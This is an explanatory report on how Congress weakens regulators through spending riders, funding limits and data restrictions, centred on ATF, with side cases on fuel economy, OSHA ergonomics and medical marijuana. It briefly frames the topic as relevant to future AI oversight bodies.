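# How legislatures weaken regulators, and what that means for AI oversight bodies

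## What does it mean to weaken a regulator on purpose, and why not just repeal its law?

A regulator is a public agency that applies a law case by case, for example by licensing gun dealers, inspecting factories, registering pesticides or supervising lenders. Legislatures delegate this work because they have neither the time nor the expertise to do it themselves. In the classic model of delegation, as Foster and Warren describe it in *From classical to progressive liberalism*, a politician gives discretion to an official because the official knows more about what a policy will do. The legislature keeps power over the agency afterwards. In the United States, Congress sets most agencies' spending every year, and it can also restrict what an agency may find out and leave its top post empty. A law can therefore stay in force while the agency responsible for it loses the ability to carry it out.

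In this report, a legislature weakens a regulator when it leaves the agency's law and duties in place but removes the money, information, access or leadership needed to carry them out. Most of the history concerns older American agencies. The question now also applies to the bodies that governments have begun to set up to oversee artificial intelligence, because they depend on legislatures for the same things.

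### Four things an agency needs

An agency needs legal authority, money, information and people, and different acts of Congress supply them. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which licenses and inspects gun dealers, is one example.

An agency gets its authority from an authorizing statute, the law that creates it and sets its powers and duties. According to Roll Call's *Bondi defends Justice Department proposal to end standalone ATF* (2025), the Homeland Security Act of 2002 places ATF within the Justice Department and outlines the director's role. Older gun laws contain the rules ATF enforces. An agency gets its money from an appropriations act, which Congress normally passes once a year. For fiscal 2026 Congress gave ATF $1.585 billion, in an act that President Trump signed on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American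 Strength* (2026).

A regulator's access to information and its staffing depend on both its authorizing statute and its appropriations act. The authorizing statute lets ATF demand gun dealers' records and enter their shops, but a policy condition in an appropriations act, called a rider, can forbid spending on a particular search or database. The statute also creates the post of director, which the president fills with the Senate's consent, while the appropriations act funds the salaries of the director's staff.

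An authorizing statute usually lasts until Congress repeals it, but an appropriations act expires and Congress has to write a new one. So anyone who wants to change what an agency does without amending its authorizing statute gets a new chance every year.

### Capture, repeal and thrift

People often describe a weak regulator as captured, meaning that it has come to serve the industry it regulates. Capture happens inside an agency, through its habits and loyalties, whereas weakening comes from outside. The gun violence prevention group Giffords made the case for capture in *ATF: Captured by the Gun Lobby* (2022). ATF found violations in 48 percent of its dealer inspections between 2016 and 2020, and about 99 percent of the dealers in violation stayed open, which Giffords took as deference to the industry.

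Amy Swearer, a lawyer at the conservative Heritage Foundation, described the same leniency to Congress as sensible policy. Swearer (2023) said in *ATF Struggles to Prove That Its Priority Is Stopping Gun Crime* that the bureau had come to treat dealers as partners and responded to clerical errors with warnings and education. The 99 percent figure does not show which view is right, because it does not separate paperwork slips from sales to traffickers.

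Capture and weakening can also make each other worse. Giffords argues that small agencies are easier to capture, and that ATF's long spells without a Senate-confirmed director made it more vulnerable to pressure. The two problems still need different remedies, and Giffords proposes both kinds. It asks Congress to lift its restrictions on dealer inventories and on the release of gun-tracing data, which would restore means that ATF lacks. It also asks the Justice Department to hold ATF's leaders to account, which addresses loyalty.

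Repeal is simpler because Congress removes the agency's duty along with its power. Nobody can then fault the agency for neglecting that duty.

Budget restraint is harder to distinguish from deliberate weakening, because both appear as a smaller budget. For fiscal 2026, the Justice Department requested about $1.16 billion for ATF, with 1,465 fewer positions than the year before. Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said at a hearing that the request would remove 541 of the investigators who inspect gun dealers and cut inspections by 40 percent. The administration gave reasons besides saving money, writing in its budget that offices had "criminalized law-abiding gun ownership through regulatory fiat". Congress refused most of the cut. If it had agreed, ATF would have kept all its legal duties to inspect, with far fewer people to carry them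 out.

### Why an opponent might keep the agency

Repeal seems like the honest course for opponents of a law, but it is politically harder than weakening the regulator. To repeal the Gun Control Act of 1968, members of Congress would have to vote by name to end the licensing of gun dealers, and then defend that vote at home. They can instead restrict the regulator's spending through a condition in a bill that funds several departments, and a member who votes for that bill can say that the vote kept the government open.

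Such a provision can be added or removed with few people outside the negotiations noticing. Representative Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican who founded a gun store, got several limits on ATF into the House's early version of the fiscal 2026 bill, but negotiators took them out. Clyde offered amendments to restore them and complained that none would get a vote on the House floor, according to a Daily Caller News Foundation report that The Daily BS (2026) republished. The obscurity hurt the gun-rights side in this case, but it can help that side just as much when negotiators add limits.

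An industry will also notice a small change in an inspection rule, while the public would notice hardly anything less than repeal. Gun dealers know how much time inspections take and that they can lose their licences, and they have a trade association to follow the details. The people who benefit when an inspection keeps a gun from a trafficker will never learn of it.

The last reason to weaken an agency rather than abolish it is to avoid blame. When an underfunded agency misses something, the press blames the agency, and the legislators who withheld the funds can hold the hearing. They cannot shift blame this way if they have abolished the agency. These reasons are inferred from incentives, and legislators rarely state them openly, but political scientists have built a theory around them.

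### Agencies that their opponents helped to design

Terry Moe set out the theory in his 1989 chapter "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure". Wikisum's *Moe*, an archived set of graduate students' reading notes, quotes the chapter page by page. "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," Moe wrote. Laws that create regulators are nearly always compromises, so the groups that fought regulation and lost still help decide how to regulate.

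The losing groups want politicians to be able to intervene in the agency, and they want appointment rules that allow political direction. They also ask for procedures that let them present evidence, appeal and delay, and for "objective" assessments that the agency must complete before it acts. Each request sounds reasonable by itself, but Moe describes the groups as "dedicated to crippling the bureaucracy".

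An agency's friends also damage it. They know that they will lose an election some day, so they try to protect the agency from whoever comes next with rigid mandates, detailed procedures and a large role for courts. Moe argues that they would never choose such designs on technical grounds. Presidents then add a layer of structure that suits them. Moe traced the pattern through three agencies. At the Consumer Product Safety Commission, both sides used structure as a weapon. At the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, labour imposed awkward requirements meant to force the agency to act, and business imposed a fragmented set of institutions. The Environmental Protection Agency became a mixture of what Congress and presidents wanted.

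Three case histories can show that a mechanism exists, but not how much of an agency's trouble came from its opponents and how much from nervous supporters. A clumsy procedure is weak evidence of sabotage, because supporters may have written it.

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast had given procedure a more benign role two years earlier, in "Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control". They proposed that much of administrative law exists for "helping elected politicians retain control of policymaking", a phrase quoted in Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*. Watching an agency closely takes time that legislators would rather spend elsewhere, and procedures reduce how much of it they have to do. When an agency has to gather and publish politically relevant information, Congress can threaten it more credibly. Constituents and courts take on some of the burden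 of enforcement. The agency also finds it harder to adopt policies opposed by the groups to which the procedures give a voice. *Political Origins of APA*, on the 1946 act that governs federal rule-making, adds that this body of law tilts policy towards the status quo.

The evidence that procedure reliably controls agencies is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined the public comment process during a reform of how Medicare, the federal health programme for older Americans, pays doctors. If Congress had designed the process to favour the reform's intended beneficiaries, the agency should have listened mainly to them, but it responded more to the physicians who expected their fees to fall. That looks closer to Moe's account, in which procedure gives the losers a way to regain influence. According to Wikisum, Moe argued against the 1987 paper in a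 follow-up a year after the chapter.

### The plan to merge ATF into the DEA

Neither theory relies on opponents admitting to anything, but gun-rights groups came unusually close to an admission in 2025. That March, the Justice Department circulated a proposal to merge ATF into the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a larger agency in the same department. Attorney General Pamela Bondi defended the plan before a House subcommittee in June, saying that "guns and drugs go together" and that the two agencies already shared task forces.

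One obstacle to the merger was a sentence in earlier spending acts that forbade using any funds to "transfer the functions, missions, or activities" of ATF to other agencies. The administration asked lawmakers to drop it, but both chambers kept it in their drafts, as Roll Call's *Spending bills reject Trump plans for DOJ overhaul* (2025) reported. House Appropriations chairman Tom Cole called the merger "basically an authorizing decision", which a spending bill should not make. The final act kept the sentence, and so in practice made that decision by blocking the merger. By January 2026 the Justice Department seemed to have backed away from the idea, according to Roll Call's *Spending package would reject proposed DOJ restructuring* (2026), and for fiscal 2027 it requested $1.652 billion for a separate ATF.

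Groups on both sides of the gun debate had opposed the merger. Giffords said that it would weaken efforts against traffickers and lawbreaking dealers. The gun-rights side feared the reverse. The fullest statement is a letter to Bondi from seven organizations, published as Gun Owners of America's *12 Problems With ATF DEA Merger* (2025). About half of its twelve reasons concern how strong a merged agency would be, or how hard it would be to restrain:

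- ATF had some 5,000 employees and a $1.5 billion budget. The DEA had about 10,000 employees and $3.3 billion, which a future Democratic administration could turn towards guns.
- The DEA could add nearly 700 intelligence analysts and 20 tactical teams, against ATF's five.
- A future Congress would find it harder to cut ATF's money without seeming soft on drugs.
- Gun owners can easily identify and criticize a separate ATF. Inside a popular agency it would escape much of that scrutiny, and pharmaceutical companies would drown out gun owners' lobbying.

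The signatories also object that a merger would associate a constitutional right with drug crime, and that timid Republicans would claim to have abolished ATF and then do nothing more. They want ATF abolished, but only once Congress has eliminated the National Firearms Act and the Gun Control Act. Until then, they want the bureau to stay separate, with "anemic funding, anemic resources, anemic staffing".

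These seven groups said in writing that they preferred a weak ATF to a merged one. One of them, the Citizens Committee for the Right to Keep and Bear Arms, repeated in its own release that ATF should continue "with limited funding and scope" under congressional oversight. The groups did not want the agency abolished because the gun laws would remain and someone else would have to enforce them. As long as the laws stand, a small and unpopular enforcer suits opponents of those laws better than a strong one.

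Not all opponents of the merger shared this strategy. Lawrence Keane of the NSSF, the firearms industry's trade association, wanted to keep a regulator that the industry understood and worked with, in place of "a behemoth that has no culture of regulating the industry". Such a regulator need not be weak. The Firearms Policy Coalition's *FPC Opposes DOJ’s Dangerous ATF-DEA Merger Proposal* (2025) objected to an authoritarian "super-agency". Texas Gun Rights' *Congress Slashes ATF Budget & Stops DEA Merger* welcomed the blocked merger and the House's proposed budget cut, then demanded immediate abolition. The libertarian writer J.D. Tuccille thought a merger might even help. His *Will Absorbing the ATF Into the FBI Rein in Each Agency's Abuses?* (2025) suggested that a broader agency would feel less need to go looking for gun offences, but warned that a badly designed one would have the old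 hostility and more power.

The two sides have not always held these positions. The groups' letter quotes two gun-control advocates, Arkadi Gerney and Chelsea Parsons, who in 2015 wanted to merge ATF into the FBI because the FBI had the political clout and resources that ATF lacked. Whether a merger strengthens or weakens gun enforcement depends on who runs the new agency and what money comes with it.

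### The case for the limits

There is a constitutional argument for spending limits. The Constitution allows no money to leave the Treasury without an appropriation made by law, and it gives the power to appropriate to Congress, the branch closest to the voters. The head of ATF is not elected, but members of Congress are, and the yearly funding bill is their one regular chance to refuse to pay for something they think an agency should not be doing. In setting out the objections to delegation, McCubbins traces the underlying worry to the Jeffersonians, who wanted Congress to write concrete, specific statutes because they thought officials with wide latitude to interpret the law would end up making it.

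A rider passes both chambers and goes to the president, just as the authorizing statute did. On this view, "weakening" is the losing side's word for a later majority's decision, and no Congress has to keep funding what an earlier one wanted.

Swearer testified that ATF has real value against gun crime, and also described its failures in detail. In Operation Fast and Furious, which began in 2009, agents in Phoenix let traffickers buy more than 2,000 guns and recovered only about 100. Criminals used some of the rest in serious crimes, including the fatal shooting of a Border Patrol agent.

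The dispute over pistol braces bears more directly on Congress's role, because ATF changed its position while Congress left the definition of a short-barrelled rifle unchanged. A brace attaches to a large pistol and helps a shooter, originally a disabled veteran, fire it one-handed. In 2012 ATF decided that a brace did not turn a pistol into a short-barrelled rifle, which owners must register under the National Firearms Act of 1934. It wavered in 2015, returned to roughly its first position in 2017, and reversed itself in a rule that took effect in January 2023. Gun owners had bought millions of braces by then, and Swearer estimated that the new rule burdened perhaps as many as one million people. Owners had to register the weapon, alter it or give it up, or risk up to ten years in prison.

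Swearer also objected to the "zero tolerance" policy that ATF adopted towards dealers in January 2022. The bureau revoked 3.3 licences a month in 2020 and 14 a month between July 2022 and February 2023. Swearer had no inspection count for 2020, a pandemic year, so some of that increase may reflect more inspections. The comparison with the nine months before July 2022 is firmer. Inspections rose by about a quarter and revocations by about 150 percent.

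The remedies Swearer asked Congress for would all change the law openly. Lawmakers could define a "wilful" violation, limit the offences for which a dealer can lose its licence, overrule the brace rule by statute, or take short-barrelled rifles out of the National Firearms Act.

Defenders of riders have a good reply. A president will veto a bill that overturns the administration's own rule, but cannot so easily veto the bill that funds the Justice Department. An agency can reinterpret a statute within a year or two, and a rider may be the only way for Congress to respond in time. If the agency acted first, without a vote in Congress, a rider that blocks the new interpretation arguably restores the law that Congress wrote.

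### Telling control from weakening

This disagreement suggests a practical test. A limit weakens an agency if it leaves the agency's duty in place but removes the means of carrying it out, whatever the motive and whether or not the agency deserved it. Openly changing the rule is ordinary democratic control. The test classifies the ATF examples as follows.

| Limit on ATF | The duty in law | The means | Result |
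|---|---|---|---|
| Take short-barrelled rifles out of the National Firearms Act | Ends | No longer needed | Control |
| Fund no work on individuals' requests to regain gun rights | Remains | Gone | Weakening |
| Fund no registration under the National Firearms Act | Remains | Gone | Weakening |
| Fund no enforcement of the pistol brace rule | Statute unchanged, agency's new reading blocked | Gone for that rule only | Disputed, nearer control |
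| Forbid moving ATF's functions elsewhere | Remains | Unchanged | Neither |

The second row works against gun owners, so a test that counts it as weakening at least doesn't serve only one side of the gun debate. Federal law bars some people from having firearms, and section 925(c) of title 18 lets them apply to have the bar lifted. Congress left that section in force but, in the same paragraph that funds ATF, forbade the bureau to spend any money on applications from individuals. Corporations may still apply.

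Defunding a legal requirement without repealing it can hurt the people the cut is supposed to help. In July 2025 Congress cut the tax on some National Firearms Act items to zero but left registration in place. Clyde's dropped provision would have defunded that registration, and a similar one appeared in the House's fiscal 2027 bill in April 2026, according to Bearing Arms' *New Funding Bill for DOJ Includes Big Cut to ATF Budget* (2026). If the bill works only by withholding money, the owner of a short-barrelled rifle would still have to register it or risk prison, but no office would be allowed to accept the form.

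The test identifies the form of a restriction but does not show whether the restriction is wise. It works better for later changes than for restrictions in an agency's founding statute, which, as Moe showed, the agency's supporters and opponents both shape. It also provides no threshold for judging general budget cuts. The same House bill would give ATF $1.3 billion, which is $285 million below the 2026 level and $352 million below the president's request, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft of its own version on 12 November. Judging a cut of that size requires knowing which of ATF's legal duties would go undone and whether Congress was prepared to repeal them.

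## How does a spending rider stop an agency from enforcing a law that is still in force?

A spending rider bars an agency from using its appropriation for a particular task. It is usually one sentence in an appropriations act, which begins "none of the funds made available by this Act may be used to" and names the task Congress wants stopped. The law that assigns the task doesn't change, but the agency can't use those funds to pay staff to carry it out. A general budget cut, by contrast, leaves the agency's managers to choose which duties to neglect.

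### From a clause to a prohibition

Federal officials may spend money only for purposes that Congress has funded, and a rider removes one of those purposes. Because an inspector's salary comes out of the appropriation, an hour of work on a task the rider forbids is forbidden spending, even if the agency buys nothing.

Under the Antideficiency Act, officials can be punished personally for spending that a rider forbids. *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019), by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan staff who advise Congress, explains that the act bars an agency from spending on a purpose for which Congress has provided no money. An agency that finds it has done so must report the breach to the president and Congress, and send a copy to the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The agency can suspend or dismiss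 the employee responsible, and a wilful offender risks a fine of up to $5,000 and two years in prison. Prosecutors have apparently never brought such a case, so in practice officials worry more about the report, and about the members of Congress who wrote the rider and will vote on next year's budget.

An agency can't get around a rider with free help, because the same act forbids officials to accept voluntary services except in emergencies. Other rules stop it from topping up its appropriation with outside money. An official who doubts whether a plan would breach a rider can ask GAO for a decision in advance. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of ATF asking whether a new computer system for gun dealers' records would count as the "consolidating or centralizing" that one rider forbids. Dropping the plan is safer than asking, so a vague rider can stop more work than its text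 requires.

Instructions in a committee's report on the bill do not bind an agency as a rider does, unless the act itself adopts them. An agency that ignores them may still face political consequences.

### Getting into a bill that has to pass

A separate bill to stop ATF from carrying out part of the Gun Control Act would need committee time, floor time in both chambers and, usually, 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Congress can instead put the same restriction in one sentence of the appropriations act for the Commerce and Justice Departments, which also funds the FBI, the federal prisons and NASA. That act came to $82.6 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Opponents of a rider have to negotiate it out or vote against all of that money. The president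 also has to sign or veto the whole act, because the Supreme Court struck down the line-item veto in 1998.

Both chambers have rules intended to keep legislation out of spending bills. House Rule XXI forbids provisions "changing existing law" in a general appropriations bill, and Senate Rule XVI restricts legislative amendments to such bills. The rules are meant to leave lawmaking to the committees that know the subject and to stop members from withholding government funding to force a policy change.

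House precedents allow a rider that merely declines to fund something, called a "limitation," because Congress need not pay for everything it has authorized. A clause that gives officials a new duty, or makes them decide something that existing law does not ask them to decide, counts as legislation, and a member can object to it by raising a point of order. This is why riders use stilted negative wording. "None of the funds shall be available to act on applications" is permissible, although it has almost the same effect as "ATF shall not act on applications," which would change the law.

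Members can also set the rules aside. The rules apply only if a member objects, and the House often agrees to waive objections to a spending bill's text before debating it. In March 1995 senators overruled their presiding officer to keep an amendment by Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas that halted new listings of endangered species. After that, the Senate had no working bar on legislation in spending bills until it restored the old practice in July 1999. And once negotiators have merged several bills into a final package, most members get a single vote on all of it.

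The political scientist Jason MacDonald counted the provisions in enacted appropriations acts that forbade agencies to spend money on a particular purpose, and found hundreds a year ("Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions", *American Political Science Review*, 2010). Congress used them more when its policy views were further from the executive branch's, as one would expect if members use riders to overrule agencies and not just for routine bookkeeping.

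The finding adds to the theories of Moe and McCubbins, which focus on how Congress first designs an agency. Riders let a later Congress step in after the agency has shown what it intends to do. But a count of riders gives a ban on a minor expense the same weight as a ban on enforcing a major rule. It also misses cases where an agency drops a plan because a member of Congress has threatened a rider. Understanding how a rider affects an agency's work requires looking at particular cases.

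### How long a rider lasts

GAO presumes that a rider in an annual appropriations act expires at the end of the fiscal year unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. Congress can make a rider last longer with "words of futurity", such as "hereafter" or "in the current fiscal year and any fiscal year thereafter". The phrase "this or any other Act" extends a ban to money from other appropriations acts, so that the agency cannot pay for the task from a different account, but it does not by itself carry the ban into later years.

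The two best-known gun riders differ in how long they last. Congress has to renew the rider on gun research in each year's appropriations act, whereas the riders on trace data bind ATF until Congress repeals them.

Congress can make a rider permanent by adding words of futurity, so its supporters no longer have to win its renewal each year. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* recounts that Congress added such words to several ATF riders in the fiscal 2012 and 2013 acts, after gun-control groups had called for the riders' removal. Some of the riders then no longer appeared in the annual bill, because Congress did not need to repeat them. For fiscal 2017 the Obama administration asked Congress to repeal two of the permanent riders, including one that stops ATF from requiring dealers to take inventory, and Congress refused.

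Even a yearly rider seldom lapses, because when Congress misses its deadline it passes a continuing resolution, which normally extends funding "under the authority and conditions" of the earlier acts, riders included. Three continuing resolutions in a row kept the gun riders in force from October 2016 to May 2017, when the full-year act renewed them. Congress did not pass a new Commerce and Justice act for fiscal 2025, but extended the 2024 terms for the whole year. After a shutdown in the autumn of 2025, it extended them again to the end of January 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* describes. Apart from the shutdown, a one-year rider signed in March 2024 stayed in force until the new act of 23 January 2026.

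### A rider that shut out gun owners

The spending rider on restoring gun rights is the clearest example of what happens to a legal right when nobody may spend money on it. Section 925(c) allows the government to lift a person's firearms ban if the person is unlikely to be dangerous and lifting the ban would not be against the public interest. ATF investigated and decided each application until 1992, when Congress stopped funding that work. In its report, the Senate committee called the decision to restore gun rights difficult and subjective, and warned that a mistake could be devastating for innocent citizens. Gun-control advocates had publicized cases of felons who regained their rights and offended again.

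Thomas Bean was a licensed gun dealer in Texas. In March 1998, after a gun show in Laredo, he and some associates drove to Mexico for dinner. He had told them to take all guns and ammunition out of the vehicle, but they missed a box of ammunition, and Mexican officials found it. A Mexican court convicted Bean of importing ammunition and sentenced him to five years. American law then treated him as a felon, which barred him from possessing or selling guns.

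Bean applied for relief, and ATF returned the application, explaining that it had no money to consider it. The statute lets a person go to a federal district court if the government has "denied" an application. Bean sued, and both the district court and the court of appeals sided with him. In *United States v. Bean* (2002) the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that failing to act on an application is not the same as denying it. The statute gave the decision first to an agency that could investigate the applicant's character, and a judge could not take over that job. The rider therefore prevented court review as well, although it does not mention courts, because Bean needed a denial to sue and ATF could not spend money to issue one.

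The Supreme Court later decided in *Small v. United States* (2005) that the federal ban applies only to people with convictions from American courts. On that reading, Bean's Mexican conviction should never have barred him from owning a gun, and he did not need the relief that ATF could not consider.

Congress kept renewing the rider for more than thirty years, under both Republican and Democratic majorities. But the rider restricts only ATF's money, and section 925(c) gives the power to restore gun rights to the attorney general, who had delegated it to ATF by regulation. In March 2025 the Justice Department got around the rider by withdrawing that delegation. That spring Attorney General Bondi restored the gun rights of ten people, including the actor Mel Gibson, who had a misdemeanour conviction for domestic violence. Elizabeth Oyer, the department's former pardon attorney, said the department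 had dismissed her after she declined to recommend restoring Gibson's rights. In July the department proposed a permanent application process under the Office of the Pardon Attorney.

The ban on moving ATF's functions to other agencies, which blocked the DEA merger, arguably covers this change too. The department can answer that the function always belonged to the attorney general and that an office inside the department is not another agency. Whoever is right, a restriction on one bureau's account does little to constrain a superior who holds the same power and has other money. The draft that the House Appropriations Committee approved for fiscal 2027 drops the rider on gun-rights applications from the ATF paragraph.

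### Fuel economy and ergonomics

A rider can also keep an agency from updating a rule, which leaves the old one in force as conditions change. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 requires the Transportation Department to set a fuel-economy standard for light trucks, which include vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles, at the "maximum feasible" level for each model year. In 1994 the department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began to consider raising the standard. The fiscal 1996 appropriations act then barred the department from preparing, proposing or issuing any fuel-economy standard that differed from the existing ones, and Congress repeated the ban every year through fiscal 2001.

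The agency still had to set a standard each year, so it kept issuing rules that left light trucks at 20.7 miles per gallon. Meanwhile, sport utility vehicles took a growing share of the market. Congress let the ban lapse in December 2001, but the law requires at least 18 months' notice before a tighter standard applies. The first increase, to 21.0 miles per gallon, came with model year 2005, after six years of riders had helped keep the standard unchanged for nine model years.

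Nobody knows how far the agency would have raised the standard without the freeze, which had more open support than riders usually get. In September 1999 the Senate voted 55 to 40 against pressing for its end. Its supporters also had a serious safety argument. Congress commissioned a study from the National Academy of Sciences, whose panel concluded that the standards had saved a good deal of fuel. Most of the panel also thought that the lighter, smaller cars of the 1970s and 1980s, which the standards had encouraged, had probably contributed to between 1,300 and 2,600 extra traffic deaths in 1993.

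The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) faced similar bans when it tried to regulate ergonomics, the fitting of work to the body so that lifting and repeated movements do not injure people. OSHA circulated a draft standard early in 1995. Congress barred it from issuing a standard that year, and again for fiscal 1996 and 1998. OSHA published its standard in November 2000, two months before President Clinton left office. It estimated that the rule would cost employers $4.5 billion a year and bring benefits of $9.1 billion, while business groups put the cost many times higher.

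The new Congress could cancel the ergonomics rule without a rider, because the Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress overturn a recent rule by a joint resolution that a minority of senators cannot filibuster. The president still has to sign, so the act works best just after the presidency changes parties. The Senate voted 56 to 44 against the rule and the House 223 to 206, and President George W. Bush signed the resolution on 20 March 2001. This was the first successful use of the act. It also forbids an agency to reissue a cancelled rule in "substantially the same" form without a new law, and OSHA has not issued a general ergonomics standard since.

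Members voted on the resolution by name and as a separate question, which makes it far closer to ordinary democratic control than the riders were. But the riders helped make the resolution possible by delaying the rule. If OSHA had finished a standard in 1995, it would have been in force before the Congressional Review Act existed, and opponents would have needed an ordinary bill to repeal it.

### A rider that protects states

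Legislators who don't oppose regulation in general also use riders. Federal law bans marijuana, including for medical use in states that permit it. In 2014 Representatives Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican, and Sam Farr, a Democrat, both from California, won passage of a rider that bars the Justice Department from spending money to prevent states from implementing their own medical-marijuana laws. Congress has kept renewing it.

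Defendants soon asked courts to enforce the rider. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the department may not spend money on prosecuting people who strictly comply with their state's medical-marijuana law. The judges also warned that the rider did not make marijuana legal. Congress could restore the money the following year, and prosecutors could then charge people for what they had done while the rider was in force, normally for up to five years after the offense. Growers' businesses and patients' treatment therefore depend on a rider that Congress has to renew every year.

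The medical marijuana rider meets the test for weakening because the prohibition remains in force but the means of enforcing it are gone. Someone who approves of this rider but condemns the gun riders needs a reason other than the form of the restriction. One possible reason is that states now regulate medical marijuana, whereas nobody takes over when ATF stops inspecting a gun dealer. Another is that they view guns and drugs differently.

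### The House bill for fiscal 2027

The latest Commerce and Justice bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8845* (2026), uses nearly every technique described so far. At least twenty of its general provisions concern firearms. Some restrict records and trace data, and those in the table restrict ATF's rules, fees and enforcement.

| Section | Spending it would forbid | Reach |
|---|---|---|
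| 543 | Enforcing or defending the 2022 rule on gun frames and receivers | Fiscal 2027, money from any act |
| 545 | Enforcing or defending the 2023 pistol brace rule | Fiscal 2027, money from any act |
| 576 | Enforcing or defending the 2024 rule on who needs a dealer's licence | Fiscal 2027, money from any act |
| 562 | Classifying a gun with a brace as a short-barrelled rifle or shotgun | Permanent |
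| 584 | Charging ATF fees that do not already exist | Permanent |
| 585 | Enforcing the National Firearms Act for items whose tax is now zero | Permanent |

Three of these sections use the word "defend," so the Justice Department could not pay anyone to argue for one of the rules if a manufacturer sued over it. The 2022 rule extends the law on serial numbers and background checks to kits for home-made guns. The Supreme Court upheld it in March 2025, but ATF would be unable to spend money enforcing it for as long as a rider lasted. A federal court had already struck down the brace rule in 2024. Section 562 would go further by permanently stopping ATF from applying the 1934 statute itself to guns with braces, however a court or a later director interpreted the statute.

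Section 544, the vaguest, would forbid spending on any ATF regulation issued during or after the Biden administration insofar as it infringes the right to bear arms. The section does not say who decides whether a regulation does so. Because forbidden spending could violate the Antideficiency Act, an ATF lawyer would have good reason to find infringement in doubtful cases.

Section 585 addresses a problem for owners of short-barrelled rifles, who might otherwise have to register a gun with an office that could not accept the form. Its second subsection would declare that nobody violates the National Firearms Act, or any state law that incorporates it, with respect to the zero-tax items. This would end the duty as well as its enforcement, so it is more like repeal than weakening. It would also change the law, which House rules forbid in a spending bill unless members waive them.

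The condition on ATF's budget differs from all of these because ATF could lift it by working faster. The bureau could legally commit no more than 40 percent of its money unless it processed paper National Firearms Act applications within 120 days and electronic ones within 60. Forty percent of the bill's $1.3 billion is $520 million, or a little under five months' spending at an even pace. Once it had committed that amount, ATF would have to stop its arson, explosives and trafficking work as well if it was still missing the deadlines.

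Gun owners have a fair complaint about long waits for a permit the law requires, and a deadline is a reasonable remedy. The text is unclear on whether one late application would breach the condition or whether ATF could rely on an average. Other parts of the bill would make the deadline harder to meet by cutting ATF's budget and ruling out new fees that might pay for more examiners. Section 585 might also forbid ATF to process applications for the zero-tax items, if processing counts as enforcement. ATF would then have to meet the deadline mainly with applications for machine guns and destructive devices such as grenades.

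The fiscal 2027 bill is not law. The committee approved it on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). It went onto the House calendar two days later, and *US HB8845* (2026), a page on the legislative tracker LegiScan, listed no further action as of September. House drafts often contain restrictions that Congress does not enact. The committee's fiscal 2017 bill would have stopped ATF from collecting reports of multiple rifle sales in states along the Mexican border, and section 549 of the fiscal 2027 bill contains a similar ban.

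ATF remains under the riders that Congress enacted in January, including the one that stopped it from considering Bean's application, because the current stopgap extends the 2026 Commerce and Justice act with its conditions (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*). The stopgap funds the government at 2026 levels until 11 December, and the Senate committee had released drafts of all twelve of its own spending bills by 16 November, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026). Negotiators were still working on a further stopgap on 4 December (Rosenberg, *Quote of the Day*, 2026).

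## What happens when a regulator may not collect, search or share data?

Congress can limit what a regulator knows as well as what it does. Several riders restrict how ATF collects, searches, keeps and shares gun records. Congress has placed similar limits on other agencies' work, such as the Federal Trade Commission's studies of insurance and the Consumer Product Safety Commission's disclosures about products. The gun limits are the clearest example because each affects a different part of one routine job, tracing a gun.

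### Tracing one gun

Suppose police find a pistol at the scene of a shooting. They send its maker, model, calibre and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center. Staff there ask the manufacturer which wholesaler received the pistol, then the wholesaler which shop received it, then the shop who bought it. The shop looks up the gun in its logbook and finds the buyer's Form 4473, the federal form that customers fill in when they buy a gun from a dealer. Detectives can then visit the buyer. These visits often produce new leads, according to a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, but the paper trail usually ends with that buyer. If the buyer resold the pistol privately, federal law required no record of that sale.

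ATF ran 614,995 gun traces in fiscal 2024 and identified a buyer in 464,325 traces that year, according to its proposed rule *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). For traced guns, the median time between sale by a shop and recovery by police was a little over three years.

The table shows the four limits.

| Limit | What no money may pay for | In force | Effect on a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
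| Collecting | "Consolidating or centralizing" dealers' sales records in the Justice Department | Since fiscal 1979, permanent since 2012 | ATF has to ask each company in turn |
| Searching | Electronic retrieval of closed dealers' records "by name or any personal identification code" | Since fiscal 1997, renewed yearly | ATF can go from a gun to its buyer, but not from a buyer to other guns |
| Keeping | A background-check system that holds approved buyers' identities for more than 24 hours | Since fiscal 2004, permanent since 2012 | The FBI cannot easily correct a mistaken approval |
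| Sharing | Disclosing the trace database, with exceptions mainly for police and prosecutors | Since fiscal 2003, permanent since 2008 | The public cannot learn which dealer sold the gun |

### No central file of sales

Congress first banned the collection of gun sales records to block a Carter administration plan to make dealers report their sales every quarter. It did so with a rider, which it renewed every year until it made the ban permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024). In 1986 Congress added a similar ban to the Gun Control Act. No new regulation may require dealers to transfer their records to a government facility, or set up any "system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions". The same section of the U.S. Code still lets the government ask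 what happened to a particular gun during a criminal investigation, so traces remain legal. The Brady Act of 1993 also banned building a registry from background checks. None of these bans ended registration under the National Firearms Act.

The ban on collecting data takes up police time, but the 1986 law is ordinary democratic control. Congress openly decided that ATF should not have a general gun registry, and no statute requires the bureau to run one.

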